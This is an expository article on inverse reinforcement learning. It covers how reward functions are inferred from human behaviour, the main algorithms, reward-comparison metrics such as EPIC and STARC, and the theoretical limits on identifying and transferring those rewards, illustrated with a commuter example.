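# The Reliability of Human Reward Functions Inferred by Inverse Reinforcement Learning

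## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from a record of their behaviour, such as the routes a driver took. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for the person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses of IRL that include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flying and predicting the routes of taxis. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a study of Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its researchers fitted a reward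 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### A commuter's choices

Suppose a commuter drives to work each morning by either the motorway or a back road. Researchers model this kind of situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* are the situations the commuter can be in, such as about to leave home, on a clear motorway, stuck in a jam, or at work. Its *actions* are the choices available in each state. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another; for example, taking the motorway might lead to a jam one morning in four. The *reward function* scores each action in each state. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for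 81% as much as an immediate one. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as taking the motorway with probability 0.8 and the back road with probability 0.2 when leaving home.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the inverse problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The analyst knows the states and actions, and usually the dynamics and discount factor, and looks for a reward function under which a person's observed choices are optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

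The assumption that people act optimally also makes it hard to explain why their choices vary. An MDP generally has a single best action in each state, as Rawat and Rust point out, so an optimal commuter would take the same road every day. A commuter who takes the motorway on 80 days out of 100 is optimal only if the two roads are equally good, and even then optimality doesn't explain why they take it on 80 days rather than 50. Most later methods therefore allow for noise in people's choices.

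It is often enough to copy an expert's behaviour without knowing the reward function behind it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm whose performance comes close to the expert's "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". The algorithm works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the road and tolls paid. A learner that matches the expert's average total for each feature earns the same reward on average, whatever the weights are.

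A copied policy of taking the motorway four days in five is useless on the day the motorway closes. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy unusable, while the reward function behind it still applies. The other motive for IRL is to understand the demonstrator. Ng and Russell, for example, wanted models of how people and animals learn. This purpose has a stricter standard of success. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a false account of the demonstrator's preferences is acceptable for imitation as long as it helps the imitation, but anyone using IRL to learn what a person wants needs the true account.

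### From rewards to choices

To reason backwards from choices, the analyst needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards produce choices in the first place. The most widely used one has three linked equations. The value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′

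The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over every available action b

And the value of being in a state is

V(s) = σ × log of the sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over every available action b

The number σ is the noise scale. The probability that the commuter takes the better road approaches 1 as σ shrinks towards zero, and 1/2 as σ grows. Substituting the first equation into the third gives the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to that of its best action. The soft version replaces this maximum with a smoothed one, so each additional available action raises the state's value. When σ is 1, a commuter stuck in a jam with two ways out, each worth −2, is in a state worth −2 + ln 2, or about −1.31.

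Some researchers apply the softmax rule to the ordinary, hard values of Q. This is called *Boltzmann rationality*. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but mistakes occur, and the person evaluates each option as if they would choose perfectly from then on. In the soft version, the person's plans allow for noisy choices later. Skalse and Abate defend the soft version by comparing two train journeys. A route with several connections may be slightly faster if every connection works out, but a traveller with limited attention may sensibly prefer the direct train.

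An analyst can infer different rewards from the same record depending on which of the two versions they use. Suppose the back road later splits into two lanes, all three ways to work are equally good, σ is 1 and there is no discounting. Under Boltzmann rationality, the commuter takes the motorway half the time and each lane a quarter of the time. Under the soft model, the commuter takes each way a third of the time. If the record instead shows a commuter taking the motorway half the time and each lane a quarter of the time, an analyst using Boltzmann rationality concludes that all three ways are equally good, while one using the soft model concludes that the motorway is better than either lane by 0.69.

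### Maximum causal entropy IRL

The soft model comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to models of large populations.

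Many policies match the commuter's average travel time, tolls and other features. The method picks the most random of them, on the principle that an analyst should assume no structure beyond what the data require. "Causal" means that the measure of randomness conditions each action only on what the commuter knew at the time. A 2008 version instead measured the randomness of whole journeys, including chance events on the road. This does no harm when actions have certain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 version models the commuter as a risk-seeker who acts as though a high enough payoff made a lucky outcome more likely.

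Solving this problem gives the softmax rule, in which the feature weights act as the reward function. The algorithm finds these weights by trial and correction. The commuter example has one feature, "took the motorway", with weight θ, and σ is set to 1.

1. *Solve for the policy.* Start with θ = 0. The roads look equally good, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of 0.5.
2. *Compute the expected features.* Under this policy the commuter averages 0.5 motorway trips a day.
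3. *Compare with the data.* The real average is 0.8, so the model falls short by 0.3.
4. *Adjust the weights.* Add the shortfall, times a step size, to θ. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.3.

The steps then repeat. On the second pass, the model predicts 57% and θ rises to 0.53. On the third, it predicts 63% and θ rises to 0.70. The corrections shrink until θ settles at 1.39, where the model predicts exactly 80%. In a larger problem, step 1 is a backward sweep through the soft Bellman equation and step 2 is a forward simulation of the policy. Classic versions need known dynamics and few enough states to enumerate, because every correction requires solving the whole planning problem again.

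Gleave and Toyer prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure performs maximum likelihood estimation, moving towards the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Treating it as maximum likelihood estimation lets researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The original justification from entropy then no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

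### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, returns a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas maximum causal entropy IRL returns a single one. The analyst begins with a *prior*, which states how plausible they consider each reward function before seeing any data. Boltzmann rationality gives the probability of the observed choices under each reward function. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*. For all but small problems, nobody can write the posterior down, so a program samples from it. The program proposes a small change to the current reward function, calculates how much more or less probable the new one is given the data and the prior, accepts or rejects it accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The frequency with which it visits different reward functions approximates the posterior.

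For the commuter with σ = 1 and a flat prior, 80 motorway days out of 100 give a posterior centred near 1.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If only 10 days are observed and 8 are motorway days, the proportion is the same but the standard deviation is about 0.9, so a preference for the back road cannot be ruled out. The single-number method returns 1.39 in both cases.

Bayesian IRL requires a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that it had been demonstrated only in fairly simple settings such as small, discrete MDPs, while maximum causal entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots. Choosing a single reward function still involves a prior, though. Ng and Russell's original method looked for the reward function that put the expert ahead of every rival policy by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this gives the most probable reward function under a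 prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

### The ratio of reward to noise

Both methods above had σ handed to them. The softmax rule shows what happens without it. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms leaves

log(π(a | s) ÷ π(b | s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) ÷ σ

The commuter takes the motorway on 80 days in 100, so the odds are 4 to 1. For a one-off choice of road, the difference in Q is the difference in reward. If the noise scale is 1, the motorway is better by ln 4 = 1.39, and if the noise scale is 2, it is better by 2.77. Both combinations of reward and noise predict the same behaviour, so more observations of the same choice would not distinguish them. Behaviour determines only the ratio of reward to noise. A Bayesian analysis that treats both as unknown gives a posterior with a ridge along which this ratio is constant, and only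 the prior determines which values on the ridge are more probable.

Most researchers set σ to 1, which means measuring rewards in units of the person's own noise. This does little harm when studying one person, but it makes differences between people ambiguous. If a second commuter takes the motorway on 95 days of 100, the same arithmetic gives ln 19 = 2.94, about double the first commuter's figure. The second commuter may like the motorway twice as much, or may like it equally and make choices that are half as noisy. Comparing weights within each person avoids the problem, since σ cancels out of any ratio. For example, if a minute on the road lowers the reward by 0.1 and a pound in tolls lowers it by 0.5, a minute is worth 20 pence at any noise scale.

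Economists independently built nearly the same model, called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rust's 1987 version extended McFadden's work from the 1970s on single choices, and economists use it mainly to forecast how people will respond to taxes and other policies. In this model, the commuter never errs, but takes the best road each morning given considerations that the analyst cannot see, such as a child to drop off or a tank running low. If the effects of these considerations follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, independently for each action and each day, the choice probabilities exactly follow the softmax rule and the values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to this model. The 20 back-road days were the right choices under the economists' interpretation, but mistakes under that of Bayesian IRL. The record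 of routes cannot show which interpretation is correct, so anyone designing a navigation system that steers drivers away from their mistakes has to choose one.

### Three questions and their scores

The reliability of an inferred reward function involves three questions: whether it matches what the person really values (accuracy), whether it differs between people or one function would serve everybody, and whether it still gives good answers in a new environment (transfer). Researchers score the answers in several ways, and the scores disagree even for a commuter choosing between two roads. Suppose the motorway's true reward is 1.39 higher than the other road's, with a noise scale of 1, and three analysts infer differences of 2.77, 0.10 and −0.10. Regret here is the true reward lost each day by a car that always takes the road with the higher inferred reward.

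| Inferred advantage of the motorway | Error in the weight | Predicted share of motorway days | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 1.39 | 94% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.29 | 52% | 0 |
| −0.10 | 1.49 | 48% | 1.39 |

The errors in the weight are almost equal, but only the last analyst's car takes the wrong road, and it does so every day. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the point more generally in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward function by a million greatly changes its values without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with very small values is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

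Prediction of held-out choices, which the analyst did not use for fitting, is the only score in the table that does not require knowing the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues used this score in their 2008 work on Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths. But forecast accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of advice. In the table, the second and third analysts make almost the same forecast but give opposite advice, while the first forecasts badly but gives perfect advice. Accurate forecasts are also little evidence that a reward function will transfer to new dynamics. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward function is simply the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but each action's reward includes everything the person expected to gain afterwards under the old dynamics, so its predictions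 can fail once the dynamics change.

Held-out choices can also test whether people differ. If one commuter takes the motorway 80% of the time and another takes it 20% of the time, a single reward function fitted to both will assign the two roads equal reward. It will match the total traffic on each road but predict neither driver's choices well. Separate reward functions would predict each driver's later choices better. This would be evidence that the drivers differ, but it would not show whether they differ in what they value or in how noisily they choose.

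Regret comes closest to what a user cares about, but it applies to only one environment at a time. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The learned reward causes no regret while A is available, but once A disappears it leads the machine to choose C, the outcome the user likes least. Computing regret also requires training a policy on the learned reward, so a poor result may be due to the training rather than the reward.

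Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions directly. It first removes the effects of potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, so a bonus for entering a state is cancelled on leaving it. This never changes which policies are best. To remove shaping, EPIC adds and subtracts average rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen set of transitions, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores differences of scale. The three analysts in the table score 0, 0 and 1.

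A small EPIC distance guarantees small regret, even under changed dynamics, provided the chosen transitions cover those the optimal policies would use. But the guarantee is loose. The bound on regret is 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, K is a penalty for poor coverage and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,600K‖R‖D.

Gleave and colleagues showed in a simulated maze that IRL can produce a policy that performs well and a reward that fails to train new ones. They used adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a policy together, on demonstrations generated from a known true reward. The resulting policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 in two variants, close to the −5.19 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. This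 failure could have been anticipated from the learned rewards' EPIC distances from the true reward, which were 0.57 and 0.78. A reward learned from preference comparisons (judgements of which of two outcomes is better) had a distance of only 0.07, and the policy trained on it scored −5.57.

EPIC can also miss errors in a reward function. The same researchers tested it on a reward function identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a false goal. Measured over random wandering, which seldom reaches the false goal, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017. The distance rose to 0.40 when expert journeys were mixed in. Covering a wider range of transitions has its own drawback. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are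 inaccurate.

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to give stronger guarantees than EPIC. Like EPIC, it removes the effects of shaping and scale before measuring distance, but it also treats two reward functions as equal if they differ only in how they spread an action's reward over its possible outcomes. They proved that the STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret must be low when the distance is small and high when it is large. They also showed that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret.

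STARC's firmer guarantee holds for one set of dynamics. Suppose one reward function gives the motorway −4 in a jam and 0 otherwise, a second always gives it −1, and jams occur one morning in four. Both average −1, so STARC puts them at distance zero. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to three in four, the first average falls to −3 while the second stays at −1. STARC therefore suits judging accuracy in a known environment, while EPIC, which deliberately leaves out the dynamics, is closer to judging whether a reward function will transfer to a new one.

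Weight error, regret, EPIC and STARC all require a comparison with the true reward function, which nobody has for a real commuter. Gleave and colleagues concede that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest looking instead for clusters of similar reward functions learned by different methods or from different data. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a behavioural model, because errors in that model can affect all their results in the same way.

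## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

An analyst who could watch a commuter forever, and who knew the dynamics, the discount factor, the noise scale and the correct behavioural model, would learn the commuter's policy, meaning the probability of each choice in each situation. The reward function would still be partly unknown. With n states and k actions, it consists of n × k numbers, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This count, made by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, leaves one free number per state. In a problem with 1,000 states and four actions, the policy places only 3,000 independent constraints on 4,000 rewards, and more data cannot supply the missing 1,000. Researchers call this condition *partial identifiability* and call the set of all reward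 functions that fit the behaviour the *feasible set*.

### Potential shaping

The free numbers are the potentials used in shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions after discounting are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next addition, and discounting shrinks the last remaining term to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every path from the same starting point, so shaping doesn't change which path is best.

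Noisy choosers don't give the game away either. Suppose shaping lowers the value V of every state by its potential. The value of an action becomes

r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

averaged over the possible next states. All the actions in s lose the same Φ(s), and the softmax rule depends only on differences between actions, so the probabilities stay as they were.

In a small example with a discount factor of 0.9, a person at a starting point chooses left or right. Left gives a reward of 1 and leads to A, and right gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. The person then stays at A or B forever and receives no further reward. We then shape this reward with a potential of 0 at the start and at A, and 10 at B.

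| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | 1 | 1 |
| Going right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Each step in A | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Total value of left | 1 | 1 |
| Total value of right | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 |

Losing 1 at every step forever is worth −10, which explains the last row. With a noise scale of 1, the person goes left 73% of the time under either reward function. But the two functions describe very different people. One is indifferent to B, while the other receives a large reward for turning right and then a penalty at every step forever.

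If left instead leads to B and right to A, then under the shaped reward left is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 and right is worth 9, so a machine that relied on it would send the person right. But the true reward at A and B is zero, so left is still better for the person by 1.

### The logarithm of the policy

Cao and colleagues proved that the analyst can pick any value function v at all and find exactly one reward function that has these values and produces the observed policy:

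r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) − γ × the average of v(s′) + v(s)

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which leaves r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s). This is Rawat and Rust's extreme example, and it satisfies the soft Bellman equation. With σ = 1, exp(log π) summed over the available actions is the sum of their probabilities, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Every state therefore has a value of 0, each action is worth its immediate reward, and the softmax rule returns π. A person with this reward function would have no reason to plan ahead, since no state is better than any other.

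The log-policy reward can go wrong if the example is changed so that left and right both give a reward of 0, and B gives 0.1 per step. B is then worth 1, going right is worth 0.9, and the person goes right 71% of the time. The log-policy reward is −0.34 for right, −1.24 for left and 0 for staying in A or B, which predicts the 71% exactly. If the destinations were swapped, the person would go left 71% of the time to reach B. The log-policy reward would still predict 71% for right, because it includes the old value of reaching B.

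### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what ambiguity remains for several kinds of data. They assume finitely many states and actions, a task without a deadline, unlimited data, and a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the behavioural model describes. They also let the reward for a move depend on the next state as well as on the current state and the action. This adds an ambiguity beyond shaping, called S′-redistribution, in how an action's average reward is spread over its possible outcomes. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be anything. STARC disregards S′-redistribution.

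| Data from one environment | What stays unknown | Use in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices, with every tied action in use | The value of each state, and how much worse each rejected action is | Finds the best policies, but cannot rank the others |
| Noisy choices, under Boltzmann rationality or the soft model | Shaping and redistribution | Ranks all policies correctly |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the reward for moves nobody can reach | Ranks all policies correctly |
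| Noisy comparisons of any parts of journeys | The reward for impossible moves | Ranks all policies correctly |
| Noise-free comparisons of parts of journeys | The scale, and in some environments everything except order and sign | May miss the best policy when outcomes are uncertain |

Perfect behaviour reveals less than noisy behaviour. If the person in the original example always went left, the reward for right could be 0.99 or −1,000. Noise reveals the size of a preference if the analyst knows how the noise works. An optimal demonstrator who breaks ties by habit reveals even less, because the actions they never take may be just as good as the ones they do take. A reward of zero everywhere then fits again.

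Skalse and Abate point out that, for the two noisy models, every reward function in the feasible set ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, so the ambiguity does no harm if the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. The shaped reward in the example ranks policies correctly until someone moves A and B.

Comparisons of parts of journeys remove even the ambiguity from shaping. If people compare a single step with no step at all, the log odds of their answers equal the reward for the step divided by the noise scale. Someone asked about turning right would reveal a reward of 0, which rules out the 9. But this relies on people judging a step without considering where it leads, which seems hard for anyone who knows what B is like.

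All these results also assume that people discount exponentially, with the same γ at each step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) observes that all the earlier identifiability work makes this assumption. Some IRL algorithms handle hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the near future, but the papers that introduced them did not establish which rewards the algorithms can recover.

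### Why nobody can guarantee transfer

Redistribution can cause errors when the dynamics change, as with the roadworks earlier, even if the change is tiny. Suppose again that the commuter's true reward for taking the motorway is −1, jam or no jam, and that jams occur one morning in four. An analyst might instead infer a reward of −251 for a clear road and 749 for a jam. The average is still −1, so the inferred reward produces exactly the same behaviour as the true one. If the chance of a jam rises from 25% to 26%, the average under the inferred reward rises to 9, while the true average is still −1.

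Skalse and colleagues proved that, whatever average reward an analyst chooses for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function in the feasible set has those averages in the new environment. For each such action, the reward must satisfy two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. Skalse and Abate proved that even if the dynamics differ in only one state, the feasible set contains reward functions at the maximum STARC distance of 1 from each other under the new dynamics. This theorem covers optimal demonstrators, Boltzmann rationality and the soft model.

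A change in the discount factor does similar damage through shaping. Under the example's shaped reward, right is worth 9 − γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 when γ is 0.9 and 1.67 when γ is 0.88. That small drop is enough to rank right above left. With a potential of 1,000 at B, a drop to 0.899 would be enough. Skalse and Abate proved that no behavioural model that leaves shaping undetermined can guarantee transfer to a new discount factor, except in the trivial case where actions have no effect on what happens next.

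If rewards can depend on the next state, shaping alone does not change which policy is optimal, even after the dynamics change. Shaping would give the bonus of 9 for any move from the start to B, so after the swap, turning left would earn the bonus and still be worth 1. The example went wrong because its reward function gave the bonus for turning right, wherever that led. Turning right could not lead to A before the swap, so the original data are consistent with any reward for that move.

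Requiring rewards to depend only on the current state and action rules out redistribution, and with it the jam-lover example. But this doesn't ensure that rewards transfer, because the shaping bonus must then be assigned to the action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) report in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their earlier work showed that a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to all dynamics near the original, however close, unless the analyst narrows the class of possible rewards.

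These worst-case theorems establish that the data do not exclude the jam-lover, although almost any analyst would exclude him immediately. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the feasible sets of all three standard models are unbounded, so they include rewards of any size. Any limit has to come from outside the data, whether from a prior, a rule for choosing within the feasible set (covered in a later section), or the extra observations and assumptions below.

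### The same person in two environments

In the left-or-right example, watching the person for a few days after the swap would show whether they have the shaped reward. Someone with that reward would now prefer right by 17 and go left about once in 24 million choices, while the real person goes left 73% of the time.

Cao and colleagues turned this into a general method. Each environment gives an expression for the reward in terms of the observed policy and an unknown value function. If the reward is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal, which yields one linear equation for each state and action. With enough actions, these equations can determine the unknown values, of which there are two per state. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations leave only a constant undetermined, and they proved that the analyst can then recover the reward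 up to an added constant. Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour in this setting, so behaviour alone cannot determine that constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the same condition in terms of reward shaping. The condition fails when one non-trivial potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same change to the reward.

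The equations may also have no solution. This is useful, because the analyst then learns that no single reward function explains both sets of choices, and that either the person's preferences changed or the behavioural model is wrong.

For a commuter, the method could mean recording choices before and during a long motorway closure. Both the analyst and the commuter would need to know the dynamics in both periods, and a driver in the first week of a closure probably doesn't. The commuter's tastes would also have to stay the same. Observing two different people in two cities is easier to arrange but assumes that they want the same things, which is often in question.

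The theorem also allows a single environment and two discount factors. This is harder to arrange than a change of environment, such as a closed road, because an experimenter can't easily change someone's patience. In practice it would take two people with the same tastes and different, known discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a toy problem with only two experts, the researchers found that for every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward function reproduced the experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. In the researchers' full set-ups, only the true discount factors could reproduce the behaviour.

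### Checking the environments in advance

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to verify, because it refers to every possible pair of value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on a single matrix. For each action a, write down the block

[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

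where I is the identity matrix and T₁(a) and T₂(a) hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. Stack the blocks for all the actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the resulting matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. Nothing in the matrix depends on what anybody chose. An experimenter can therefore find out whether a pair of environments could reveal the reward before recruiting a single participant. The test extends to three or more environments.

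The swap fails this test because its three states require a rank of 5 and the rank is only 4. Behaviour in the two environments shows how the person values A relative to B, but not the general level of reward at the starting point, because nobody returns there. This gap matters only if some future environment sends people back to the start. For cases like this, Rolland and colleagues give a separate, weaker condition under which the reward remains ambiguous but still produces the best policy in a third environment.

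They also found an ambiguity that observing behaviour in any number of environments cannot resolve. An *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, depends only on its own past. Adding any function of the weather to the commuter's reward changes the value of every route equally, so the choice of road never reveals whether the commuter enjoys rain. A navigation system can ignore this ambiguity, but it would matter a great deal to someone advising the commuter on which city to live in.

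Restricting the form of the reward makes it easier to identify from behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as minutes and tolls, the analyst has to infer only the weights instead of a number for every state and action, and Rolland and colleagues' version of the rank test becomes easier to pass. However, the analyst must know the right features. If drivers care about road safety and the analyst leaves it out, the method can still return a definite reward, but it will be the wrong one.

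### Finite data

A rank condition is either met or not, but with noisy data it also matters how much the environments differ. Suppose that in the second environment each action leads to its old destination 99% of the time and to the other one 1% of the time. The matrix has the same rank as it does for the complete swap. But the analyst learns how the person values A relative to B from the change in the person's log odds of going left. With a noise scale of 1, the complete swap shifts these log odds by 1.8 times the difference in value between A and B, while the 1% swap shifts them by only 0.018 times that difference.

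With about 1,000 choices in each environment, the estimated change in log odds would have a standard error of roughly 0.1. The estimated difference in value between A and B would then have a standard error of 0.06 with the complete swap and 5.6 with the slight one. For comparison, the person's whole preference for left is worth 1. The slight swap would need 10,000 times as many choices to match the precision of the complete swap.

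Cao and colleagues warned that the equations should be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics produce only small errors in the answer. Rolland and colleagues added that tiny errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank itself, so a test on estimated dynamics can mislead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the rank with an angle. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that cannot be detected from behaviour there. The sets for two environments are like two pages of an open book. They always meet along one line, because a constant added to the reward cannot be detected in any environment. The wider the book is open, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to a new one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that this opening, called the second *principal angle*, controls the transfer error. According to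 *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which generates sets of environments with chosen angles between them, the learned reward transfers to any dynamics if the angle is large enough.

In practice, the environments should be as different as possible. A month without the motorway is a much better experiment than a month of slightly heavier traffic.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also guarantee that a reward learned from data in one environment still works approximately when the new dynamics are similar enough to the old. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that any change in dynamics can be ruinous, because the two results allow rewards of different sizes. If the potential at B may be 1,000, a 0.1% chance of ending up at the wrong destination already puts right ahead of left. A local guarantee can hold only if something excludes rewards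 that large.

### Deadlines and rewards that ignore the action

Behaviour in a single environment is sometimes enough to identify a reward function. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) considers people who face a deadline and whose reward function stays the same throughout. With one step left, their choices reflect only immediate rewards; with two steps left, they also reflect the rewards one move away, and so on. Observing the same person at different distances from the deadline is therefore similar to observing several people with different planning horizons.

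Their result applies to environments where each action has only one possible outcome, and it requires that the person be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. A knight on a chessboard doesn't meet this condition, because it changes square colour with every move and so can reach only squares of one colour after a given number of moves. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the reward of every light square rises by 0.9 while that of every dark square falls by 1. The discounted changes cancel over each pair of moves that begins on a light square. Any two routes of equal length from the same square pass through the same sequence of colours, so their totals change by the same amount and the knight's behaviour can't reveal that the rewards are different.

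Loops of different lengths break the pattern. Cao and colleagues, who extended the result to uncertain outcomes, give an example with three states in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. A person starting at A can return in two steps or three. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor above 1, a deadline seven steps away is long enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The reward can also be recovered up to a constant if the person can stay put at the starting state and can reach every other state from there, provided the deadline is at least one step longer than the shortest route to the farthest state.

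To use this, the analyst needs to know when the deadline is and what finishing in each state is worth, and must observe many separate episodes to estimate how choices vary with the time left. Taxi drivers near the end of a shift have a deadline, but they also get tired, and if tiredness changes what they want, the reward is no longer the same throughout.

Another approach assumes that the reward depends only on a person's state, not on their action. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in a single step. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in one environment determines such a reward, up to a constant, if chains of links connect all the states and the environment offers enough different actions. The assumption is partly testable, since many policies are inconsistent with every reward that ignores the action. Adversarial IRL relies on a similar result, but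 Cao and colleagues found that the original conditions for that result were imprecise about actions and, on some readings, insufficient.

### Actions with a known reward

Shaping works by moving reward between states, and the analyst can block it by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Call this the anchor action, a₀. Rearranging Cao and colleagues' formula gives

v(s) = r(s, a₀) − σ log π(a₀ | s) + γ × the average of v(s′) after a₀

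The only unknown on the right is v. This gives one equation and one unknown per state, and because γ is below 1, the system always has exactly one solution. Putting v back into the formula gives the reward of every other action, this time with no constant left undetermined and no need for a second environment.

Economists commonly use an option such as closing a firm as the anchor, and set its reward to zero. Sometimes there are grounds for the number, as when the firm's assets have a known resale price, but often it is a convention. If the convention is wrong by the same amount in every state, the whole reward function shifts by a constant, which does no harm. An error that varies between states can do harm. In the left-or-right example, staying put is the only action in A and B, so it has to be the anchor there. An analyst who correctly sets its reward to 0 in A, but sets it to −1 in B,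 recovers exactly the shaped reward, with its imaginary 9 for turning right. The error of 1 per step adds up to an error of 10 in the value of B. The true and shaped rewards both fit the data perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the fit.

Anyone using an anchor action should therefore ask how its true reward might vary from state to state. If the anchor is a firm's decision to close, for example, they should ask whether it costs the same to close in a boom as in a slump.

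### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An analyst may need only a prediction, not the reward function itself. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences under those taxes and used them to predict what would happen under lower ones. Past tax rates had varied too little to show this directly. Ambiguity about the reward function matters for such a prediction only if different reward functions in the feasible set lead to different predictions.

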